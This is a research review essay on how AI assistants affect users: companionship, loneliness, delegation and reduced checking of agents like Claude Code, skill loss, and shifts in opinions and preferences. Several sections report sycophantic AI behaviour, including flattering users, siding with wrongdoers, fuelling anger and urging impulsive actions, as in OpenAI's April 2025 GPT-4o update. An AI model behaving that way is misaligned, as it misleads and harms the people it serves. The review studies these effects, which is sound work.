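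How an AI replies also matters. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. Those assigned to an AI discussed a personal matter with it every other day. One version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and supporting their views, and another presented several perspectives without taking sides. With the sycophantic version, the gap between people's willingness to ask the AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. These people were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

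We can put such differences on a common scale with Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For satisfaction with social life, d was 0.20, which researchers usually call small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

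### Can people want an AI more while enjoying it less?

Growing use of a chatbot would be unremarkable if people relied on it because they enjoyed it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether people's desire to use an AI can diverge from their enjoyment of it, as sometimes happens with gambling. For four weeks, 2,028 participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about emotional topics or about UK politics.

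The researchers controlled how much the AI, a version of Meta's Llama, tried to form a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the AI joked, claimed to have emotions and told users about itself. At λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal.

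In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was on average 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster over the month. People also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although they felt less understood by the AI over time and their psychological and social health had not noticeably improved.

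Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, so some of it may have been a reaction to the study ending. The split is still a reason not to treat continued use as proof that people are enjoying themselves.

In the first week, people who discussed emotional subjects with the AI scored 7 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics. In the fourth week, the difference was 10 points. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice.

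Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore encourage some attachment through their manner, whatever people first used them for.

Other pastimes can be at least as habit-forming as AI companions. In a trial that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

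### What happens when practical users stop?

These trials gave people an AI to talk to. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from 625 people in the United States who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most were practical users: 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected involved relationships or personal reflection.

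Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Both groups had to give up AI assistants, which made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected of them.

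Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people could use AI again. That group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social interactions each day. The increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant when averaged over the two weeks (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened significantly over time. Work hours, mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

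This matters for people who have never looked to an AI for company. Under the drift hypothesis, people lose human contact because they start confiding in a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that contact can decline without confiding, because small practical questions are also reasons to talk to someone. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Without ChatGPT, the bakery owner might phone another baker about her unreliable flour supplier, and they might end up talking about her brother. The experiment is therefore evidence that practical use can reduce social contact, but not that it leads to emotional reliance.

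The reason loneliness fell is less clear. Only 7.7% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI for help or conversation. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% described little or no change in social life.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while their usual daily time on it made no difference. This would make sense if AI gradually replaces small exchanges with other people. But the researchers could not randomly assign when people signed up, and early users may differ from later ones in many ways, as they do on Claude.

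The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74% in the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who were most attached to it. The lasting effect is also hard to explain, because the 14-day group said they were still using AI less two weeks later, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

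### What did people miss about GPT-4o?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. After users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced that developers would lose API access to the model in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Many of the protesters called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and found its successors cold.

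The protests were about work as well as companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found attachment in 402 (27%). Other users complained of losing a tool they had carefully fitted into their work. Only 93 posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. These best fit the idea that attachment grows out of practical use, but a single post can't show which came first. In the larger collection studied in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 15% of posts were mainly about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and many others were about users' rights, the campaign itself or how OpenAI had handled the change.

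The reaction is better evidence that people's expectations had changed. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", which is not how people usually describe a software version. Another, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), compared the model's removal to "losing a companion". Nobody could have expected GPT-4o's manner before using it, so these expectations must have formed through use. Chandra and colleagues saw a similar change on a smaller scale. Of 59 people who came to see their AI as more empathetic and felt that it had met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or no emotional intelligence from it.

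But some of these users may have wanted company before they used GPT-4o. The people who posted also cared enough to protest, and they may not be typical of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

### How much of the hypothesis holds up?

The preference shift has the best support, because it appeared in randomised trials. But participants in those trials were asked to discuss personal matters, and none of the trials measured how many people given ordinary practical work started to confide in the AI. The evidence that this drift leads to lasting reliance is even weaker, since it comes mostly from correlations and people's own accounts. The deactivation experiment shows that using AI can affect people's social lives, but most of its participants were practical users who had not started confiding in it.

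The average effects are small. Zhao and colleagues found a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between their 14-day and one-day groups. If we treat that figure like Cohen's d, a random person in the 14-day group would have had a larger fall in loneliness than a random person in the one-day group about 53% of the time. Some AI tools may reduce loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to an AI tool built for wellbeing became slightly less lonely over a semester than students without it, with a standardised effect of 0.03.

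A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. If an AI tool made 5% of its users lonelier by two standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, average loneliness would rise by 0.10 standard deviations, the same as if every user became 0.10 standard deviations lonelier. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of people account for much of the emotional conversation on ChatGPT, so harm concentrated in a few users is quite possible.

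## Do experienced users hand over more work and check less?

Suppose the bakery owner starts using Cowork to turn her receipts into a list of expenses. At first she gives it one month's receipts, tells it which categories to use, reads each action before allowing it, and compares the finished list with her bank statement. A year later, she might hand over the whole year's accounts. She might also stop specifying the categories, allow every action without reading it, or send the list to her accountant without checking the totals.

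Any of these changes can happen without the others, so describing them all as trusting the AI more is imprecise. If she hands over a year of receipts and still checks every total, she has delegated more work without checking less. She could also stop checking the list while giving the agent the same monthly task as before.

Researchers know most about whether people approve individual steps, because the software records approvals. Much of the checking of finished work happens after the session ends, so researchers know least about that.

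### Approving steps and stepping in

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examines Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, such as changing a file, unless they switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

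Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Automatic approvals and interruptions can both rise with experience because people can supervise the same work in two ways. Suppose Claude Code is about to edit the wrong file. A new user who approves each action refuses the request, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched on automatic approval sees the edit happen and stops the agent. Both users catch the mistake, but only the second adds to the counts of automatic approvals and interruptions.

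Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. This is plausible, though the interruption rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns and new users 5%. However, experienced users may set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and longer turns give Claude more chances to go wrong. If their turns contain twice as many steps, they interrupt less often per step than new users do. The Decoder interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users grant Claude more freedom without intervening much more often.

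People interrupt for other reasons too. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in automatic approval could also occur because heavy users make up more of the experienced group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users are also very heavy users. Suppose 80 light users approve everything automatically in 15% of their sessions and 20 heavy users do so in 40%. The average among beginners is 20%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%, though no one's behaviour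 has changed. Heavy users of Bing Copilot differed from light users from the start, so this is a realistic possibility.

Manual approval doesn't mean people are checking, either. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and the company thinks approving can become a habit. We can't tell from this figure alone whether it has, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. We would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

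Anthropic reports that auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without stopping for approval, did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. The company has made auto mode the default on several plans. New users on those plans now start with a setting that experienced users once had to turn on themselves, so future rates of automatic approval will be a weaker measure of users' trust.

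### Are people setting larger tasks?

The longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled in a month and the newcomers had smaller projects.

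Anthropic also compared Claude Code tasks with freelance job advertisements and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% over seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing bugs fell by nearly half, while more sessions involved running software, analysing data and writing documents. The data are good evidence that the mix of tasks changed, but they cover about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which makes it hard to tell whether any individual became more ambitious.

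Anthropic's own employees are a more stable group. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They apparently gave less direction because the agent needed less, though the success rate relies on Claude's judgment of which tasks succeeded.

### Why do experienced chat users delegate less?

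Long-standing users of Claude's chat products were less likely than newer ones to hand over a whole task. The chat study measured how much direction people gave, while the Claude Code approval figures measure whether people allowed each action, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, even though they seem opposite. A programmer can let Claude Code edit files without asking permission and still send it twenty messages about what to change.

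How much people delegate also depends on the product. In its study of conversations from spring 2026, Anthropic had a model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decided for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About a third of this gap arose because people used the products to make different things, such as apps or recipes. The rest arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when making the same kind of thing. When the researchers compared only sessions that ran on the same model, Sonnet, the gap was 0.26 points.

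The product probably causes part of this gap, because an agent that can open files and test its own work needs fewer messages than a chatbot that relies on someone pasting text into it. "The same kind of thing" is also a loose match. It covers both a script that renames holiday photos and a script that moves money between accounts, although a mistake in the second could do more harm.

Some of the difference must also come from who chooses each product. In the survey that Anthropic linked to its logs, women used Claude Code less than men in similar occupations, and the share of sessions in which they handed over tasks with little input was 7.3 percentage points lower. If people who like to delegate are drawn to Claude Code, its users will delegate more even if the software doesn't change anyone's habits. Researchers could separate the effect of the product from the effect of who chooses it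 by testing whether the same person delegates more in one product than in the other.

The task may limit how much control people give up. Programmers can ignore the steps and run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that people may move from approval to monitoring more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The bakery owner can compare a list of expenses with her bank statement, but she has no similar way to test advice about a buyout offer.

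### From doing the work to managing agents

In October 2026, Anthropic studied the effect of agents on its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. As 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains, three agents working for one hour count as three hours, so the six-to-one ratio doesn't mean that agents produced six times as much as employees.

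People couldn't keep up with their agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Claude spent about 80% of session time waiting for someone to respond.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the researchers assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

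hours of reading = 0.75*T* / (250 × 60)

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the number of hours it would take a person to read everything their agents produce in a week: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. For non-technical staff as a whole, the reading would take about half the working week. An engineer couldn't read everything even without sleeping, since a week has only 168 hours.

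This estimate doesn't measure how much checking the work needs. Agents write a lot that nobody has to read, such as records of each step, and an engineer can test a program without reading every line. But checking a contract takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute. The estimate does show that the employee can't read everything before using it.

Employees responded by managing their agents. This "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions with Claude, and its share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. It included writing specifications for groups of agents, having one agent review another's output, and reviewing agents' performance. One engineer built an agent to sort requests from other agents. Another complained that agents reported trivial problems and emergencies with the same urgency.

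The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the increase came from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who didn't manage anyone. Hiring managers put more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical knowledge.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters produced much more code, but engineers chose when to adopt, so the increase may partly reflect who adopted first. The company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's, which is some evidence that quality did not suffer. However, people who check less also find fewer errors to reverse, so this is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the faults.

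Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. It makes the agents, its staff understand them better than most users do, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Its employees expected that AI could do 75% of their work within four years, far more than US workers in general did. Anthropic was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, and researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

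Jobs seem to have changed less elsewhere, even at a large technology company. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft in August 2026 what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Only 12.4% of the 331 answers were mainly about new work created by AI, such as directing agents, setting standards for their output or building tools for them. Other developers may have managed agents without mentioning it, because the question was about new abilities, not how they spent their time.

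### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Someone who monitors an agent needs enough skill to notice its mistakes. If delegation stops people from acquiring that skill, they will get worse at checking as they hand over more. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that people could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge, but their survey didn't measure anyone's skill.

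Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the first part of the argument with a randomised experiment. They recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. The engineers had to learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them, which is used to write programs that do several things at once. One group had a GPT-4o chat assistant, and the other had only documentation and web search. Everyone completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz on the ideas they had used.

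The Decoder reports that the AI group learned less, scoring about 50% on the quiz compared with about 65% for the others. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference too small to be statistically significant. These results might differ with a 2026 agent, which would probably finish such tasks much faster and leave people with even less to do.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging. According to PPC Land, people without AI met three times as many errors during the tasks, including errors specific to Trio that came up again in the quiz. This suggests that people learned to fix errors by running into them, and that those who used the assistant learned less about debugging because they met fewer errors.

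Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. People who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood it did best, averaging 86%. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. Only about half of the 52 participants had the assistant, so the groups using each approach were very small.

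*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, looked at effort rather than learning. It collected 936 examples from 319 people who used generative AI at work. People reported thinking less critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI, and more critically when they were more confident in their own ability. They also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work. This shift is similar to the one at Anthropic, but the survey's findings are self-reported. The link between confidence in the AI and less critical thinking may also exist because people trust the AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

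People may misjudge how much they learn. In Anthropic's survey, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that skills can erode even in people who report learning more. Shen and Tamkin could compare participants' work with their quiz results, but most users have no quiz to check themselves against. People can also misjudge their speed. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

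None of these studies measures a lasting loss of skill. Participants in the Trio experiment learned less about something new on one occasion, rather than losing an ability they already had, and a person who needed Trio every day might soon catch up. To establish a lasting loss, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI before they start using it and again after months of use, and compare them with similar people who had not used it.

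Competitive programming comes closer, because some contests still ban AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site with no enforced ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked them to the entrants in two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise competitors in person. Supervised contests can help show which programmers have learned from using AI, even when their work with AI is equally good.

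Yao concludes that the patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. The study covers years rather than minutes, but nobody assigned the programmers a way of using AI, and those who care most about winning may practise more whatever tools they have. Elite contestants also have a strong reason to keep their unaided skills, which an office worker who will never be tested without AI may lack.

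### Does cheap execution lead people to attempt new things?

People may use the time they save to do more of the same work, or to try things they would otherwise have skipped. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they would not otherwise have done. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, so these tasks would make up about 16% of all their work, if both figures measure work the same way. The 27% figure is a guess about what would have happened without AI, made by people who help build it.

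The Microsoft survey gives a better idea of what the new work is. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 developers and received 355 responses (8.9%). Three AI models sorted the answers using categories that two of the researchers had approved. One researcher independently labelled 50 answers and agreed closely with the models (a kappa of 0.87). Although the researchers asked for things that people could not do before, 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster. Another 24.2% described work that the person had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity to do, and 12.7% described work they could have done but had never started.

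One developer had a list of items to update on websites that offered no way to do it automatically. Updating them by hand would have taken 80 hours, and writing a program without AI about 30. Neither seemed worth the effort, so nobody updated the items. With AI, the developer wrote the program in an hour.

We can model this choice by assuming that a person attempts a task if it is worth more to them than the time it takes. The updates were evidently worth more than one hour to this developer but less than 30. AI cut the time from 30 hours to one, so the developer attempted the task even though the updates were worth no more than before. In a log, this old goal would look like a new interest.

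Most of the examples in the survey fit this pattern. Developers finally cleaned up old code, built small tools for themselves and added features they had put off because they expected them to take months. Others took on tasks that used to be someone else's. One programmer of server software, for example, started working on user interfaces. At Anthropic, a salesperson who presumably already wanted to sell more spent three or four hours building a dashboard that had previously been far beyond their ability.

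A few answers are harder to explain by effort alone. One developer looked forward to side projects that they "would've never considered without AI". The developer may have had no interest in such projects before, or may have ruled them out before thinking about whether they wanted to do them.

Making ideas easier to try could also give people new goals, because they sometimes find out that they care about something by trying it. Another developer now checks three or four approaches before committing, where they would once have taken the first plausible one. Someone who tries that many may end up wanting something that wasn't on the original list. Each developer answered the survey only once, so we can't tell from their answers whether AI made an existing wish feasible or the wish appeared along the way.

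## How can an AI's answers change what a person wants?

People sometimes discover what they want by reading the answer to a request. Suppose the bakery owner asks ChatGPT to draft a letter offering to buy her brother's half of the business. Reading the draft, she might realize that she dislikes formal letters, learn about a kind of deal she had never heard of, or become more attached to her plan because the draft supports it so warmly. Researchers have studied these effects separately, and mostly by measuring things like the grades people give a model's output or their views on the death penalty, which are easier to measure than a goal in life.

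### Setting a standard after seeing the results

People may not know what a good result looks like until they see some bad ones. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's standards as they grade a model's output. The researchers watched nine people who use language models at work try EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks. The model being checked, GPT-3.5, had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and settle on a set of checks.

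Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and had to work out whether that was acceptable. Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find their criteria.

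The person who saw "Nike" probably had no opinion about hashtags beforehand, but the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule already had a standard and moved it closer to the model's output. If the bakery owner asks for a warm letter, gets five stiff ones and decides that stiff is fine, she has done the same.

But the participants may have been uncovering standards they already held. Shankar and colleagues attribute some disagreements between participants and the tool to criteria that people had never put into words. To tell the difference, researchers could show one group better outputs than the other, then have both grade the same set. If the group that saw worse outputs graded more leniently, seeing those outputs would have changed its standard. This study had no such comparison. Grades are also an imperfect record of what people want, since one participant twice marked an output as bad just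 to stay consistent with earlier grades.

### Discovering an option

A person can also learn from an answer about an option they didn't know they had. Suppose the bakery owner has been leaning towards selling because she can't afford to buy out her brother, and ChatGPT mentions that she could pay him in instalments from the profits. She now plans to keep the bakery, but she may have wanted to all along, like the developer who updated those websites once AI had cut the work to an hour.

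EvalGen, which used GPT-4 to suggest criteria, provides a small example of discovery. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said they helped with writer's block. Recognising a suggestion as something you already wanted is different from starting to want it, although the two can feel the same. Nobody asked the participants to list their criteria before seeing the suggestions, so we can't tell how many were new to them.

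The order of options matters too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that AI writing suggestions anchored writers' thoughts around particular framings and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. If ChatGPT mentions instalments first, the bakery owner may spend the evening working out monthly payments and never think of finding another partner. The researchers caution that their work isn't strictly causal. So there is good reason to think that discovery changes what people pursue, but little controlled evidence on whether it changes what they ultimately want.

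### Adapting to better models

When a model improves, people change their requests to make use of it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), using image models that are now old. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to recreate it by writing at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote prompts without the user's knowledge. Each participant earned $4, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus.

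People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies than people with DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 and split the improvement into two parts:

improvement = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

Images made with DALL-E 3 matched the target more closely, and the model alone accounted for 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from participants writing different prompts once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts automatically cancelled 58% of the improvement, so GPT-4 was apparently worse than the participants at working out what they wanted.

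Everyone in this experiment had a fixed target, so their requests changed while their goal stayed the same. Outside the laboratory, people can also raise their targets when they get a better model, and this is easy to mistake for a preference shift. Jahani and colleagues include a simple model in which a person keeps refining a prompt until further effort isn't worth it. The quality at which they stop is:

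Q* = 1 − k / (c × s)

Here k is how much the person dislikes effort, c is the capacity of the AI model and s is the person's skill. If k = 0.1 and s = 1, the person stops at a quality of 0.75 with a weak model (c = 0.4) and at 0.875 with a better one (c = 0.8). They value quality and dislike effort exactly as much as before, even though they seem to have become fussier.

A better test is whether people become less happy with something they used to accept. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some do. Ibrahim and colleagues provide experimental evidence that an AI can affect what people expect from one another. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then asked about a future conversation with someone they would normally confide in. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and were more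 inclined to feel they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

In the three-week trial, participants generally felt better understood by people than by the AI. The gap was 0.56 points with the neutral AI and 0.13 with the sycophantic one. Participants who used the sycophantic AI did not feel significantly less understood by other people, but they were less satisfied with their social lives, as we would expect if their standard of comparison had risen. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. That analysis is weaker evidence than the trial itself because the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not the gap, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

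### Picking up opinions from a draft

Keeping a draft is easier than changing it, so people are more likely to keep whatever opinion it contains. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

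Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments from 2026 in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who received biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, which suggests that it can't be explained entirely by people defending what they have just written, even if an AI supplied the words. About three quarters of those who received AI help considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer like the ones on commercial chatbots did little to reduce the effect.

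*Reactive Writers* describes how this could happen. The interface draws the writer's attention to the AI's suggestion, and the writer reworks it using their own tone and experiences. The resulting argument feels like their own but includes the AI's framing of the question. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the 2023 and 2026 experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

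People can also change a judgement because an AI disagrees with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers knew was biased. Participants changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. Changing their answer may have been sensible, since the researchers had told them that the AI was trained for the task.

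All of these experiments measured opinions or judgements rather than goals. Someone can shift half a point on the death penalty and still want the same things from life. In both writing experiments, the researchers also chose which view the AI favoured, whereas an ordinary chatbot may have no consistent view on whether a baker should sell her shop. The opinion surveys came straight after the writing, so we don't know how much of the shift would remain a month later.

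### Agreeing with a plan

Suppose the bakery owner tells ChatGPT that she plans to stop speaking to her brother until he drops the idea of selling, and it replies that she is right to protect herself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this sort of agreement in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first checked how common it is, using 11 AI models and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

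In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason.

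It is less clear whether agreement strengthened anyone's commitment. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that agreed with users to one that didn't take their side, so the difference could arise because the first made people surer of themselves, the second made them less sure, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and a challenging one. Over three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

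This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier study came from the absence of criticism. The bakery owner may leave an agreeable conversation no surer of her plan than before, but a friend might have talked her out of it. Still, the sycophantic group in the three-week trial reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice than the neutral group did.

An AI can also confirm a plan by choosing which facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that this can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly and hears nothing false. By Bayes' rule, each new example changes the odds of someone's hypothesis as follows:

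odds after = odds before × p(d | h*) / p(d | h′)

Here d is the example, h* is the person's hypothesis and h′ is a rival one. The fraction shows how much more likely the example is if the person is right. Suppose the bakery owner thinks greed and exhaustion are equally likely reasons for her brother wanting to sell. ChatGPT gives her five separate signs of greed, each twice as likely if greed is the reason. Her odds in favour of greed go from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. That would be the correct conclusion from a fair sample of his behaviour, but ChatGPT picked the five signs because they fitted what she had said.

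To test this, the researchers had people look for a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Random examples that fitted the true rule sometimes contradicted a person's guess, while a sycophantic AI kept supplying examples that confirmed it. Even an ordinary GPT model raised people's confidence between the first and third rounds, by 5.4 points on average. Individual changes varied widely (the standard deviation was 22.7), so many of the 105 participants must have become less confident. Number puzzles also have a right answer, which a decision about a family business may not have.

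### How ratings feed back into the model

The answers that some users like can affect what later users receive. Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, the replies are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. User ratings can be part of the score. If people give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, the next version will tend to agree more, including with people who never rated anything.

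This contributed to a well-known failure in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

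OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

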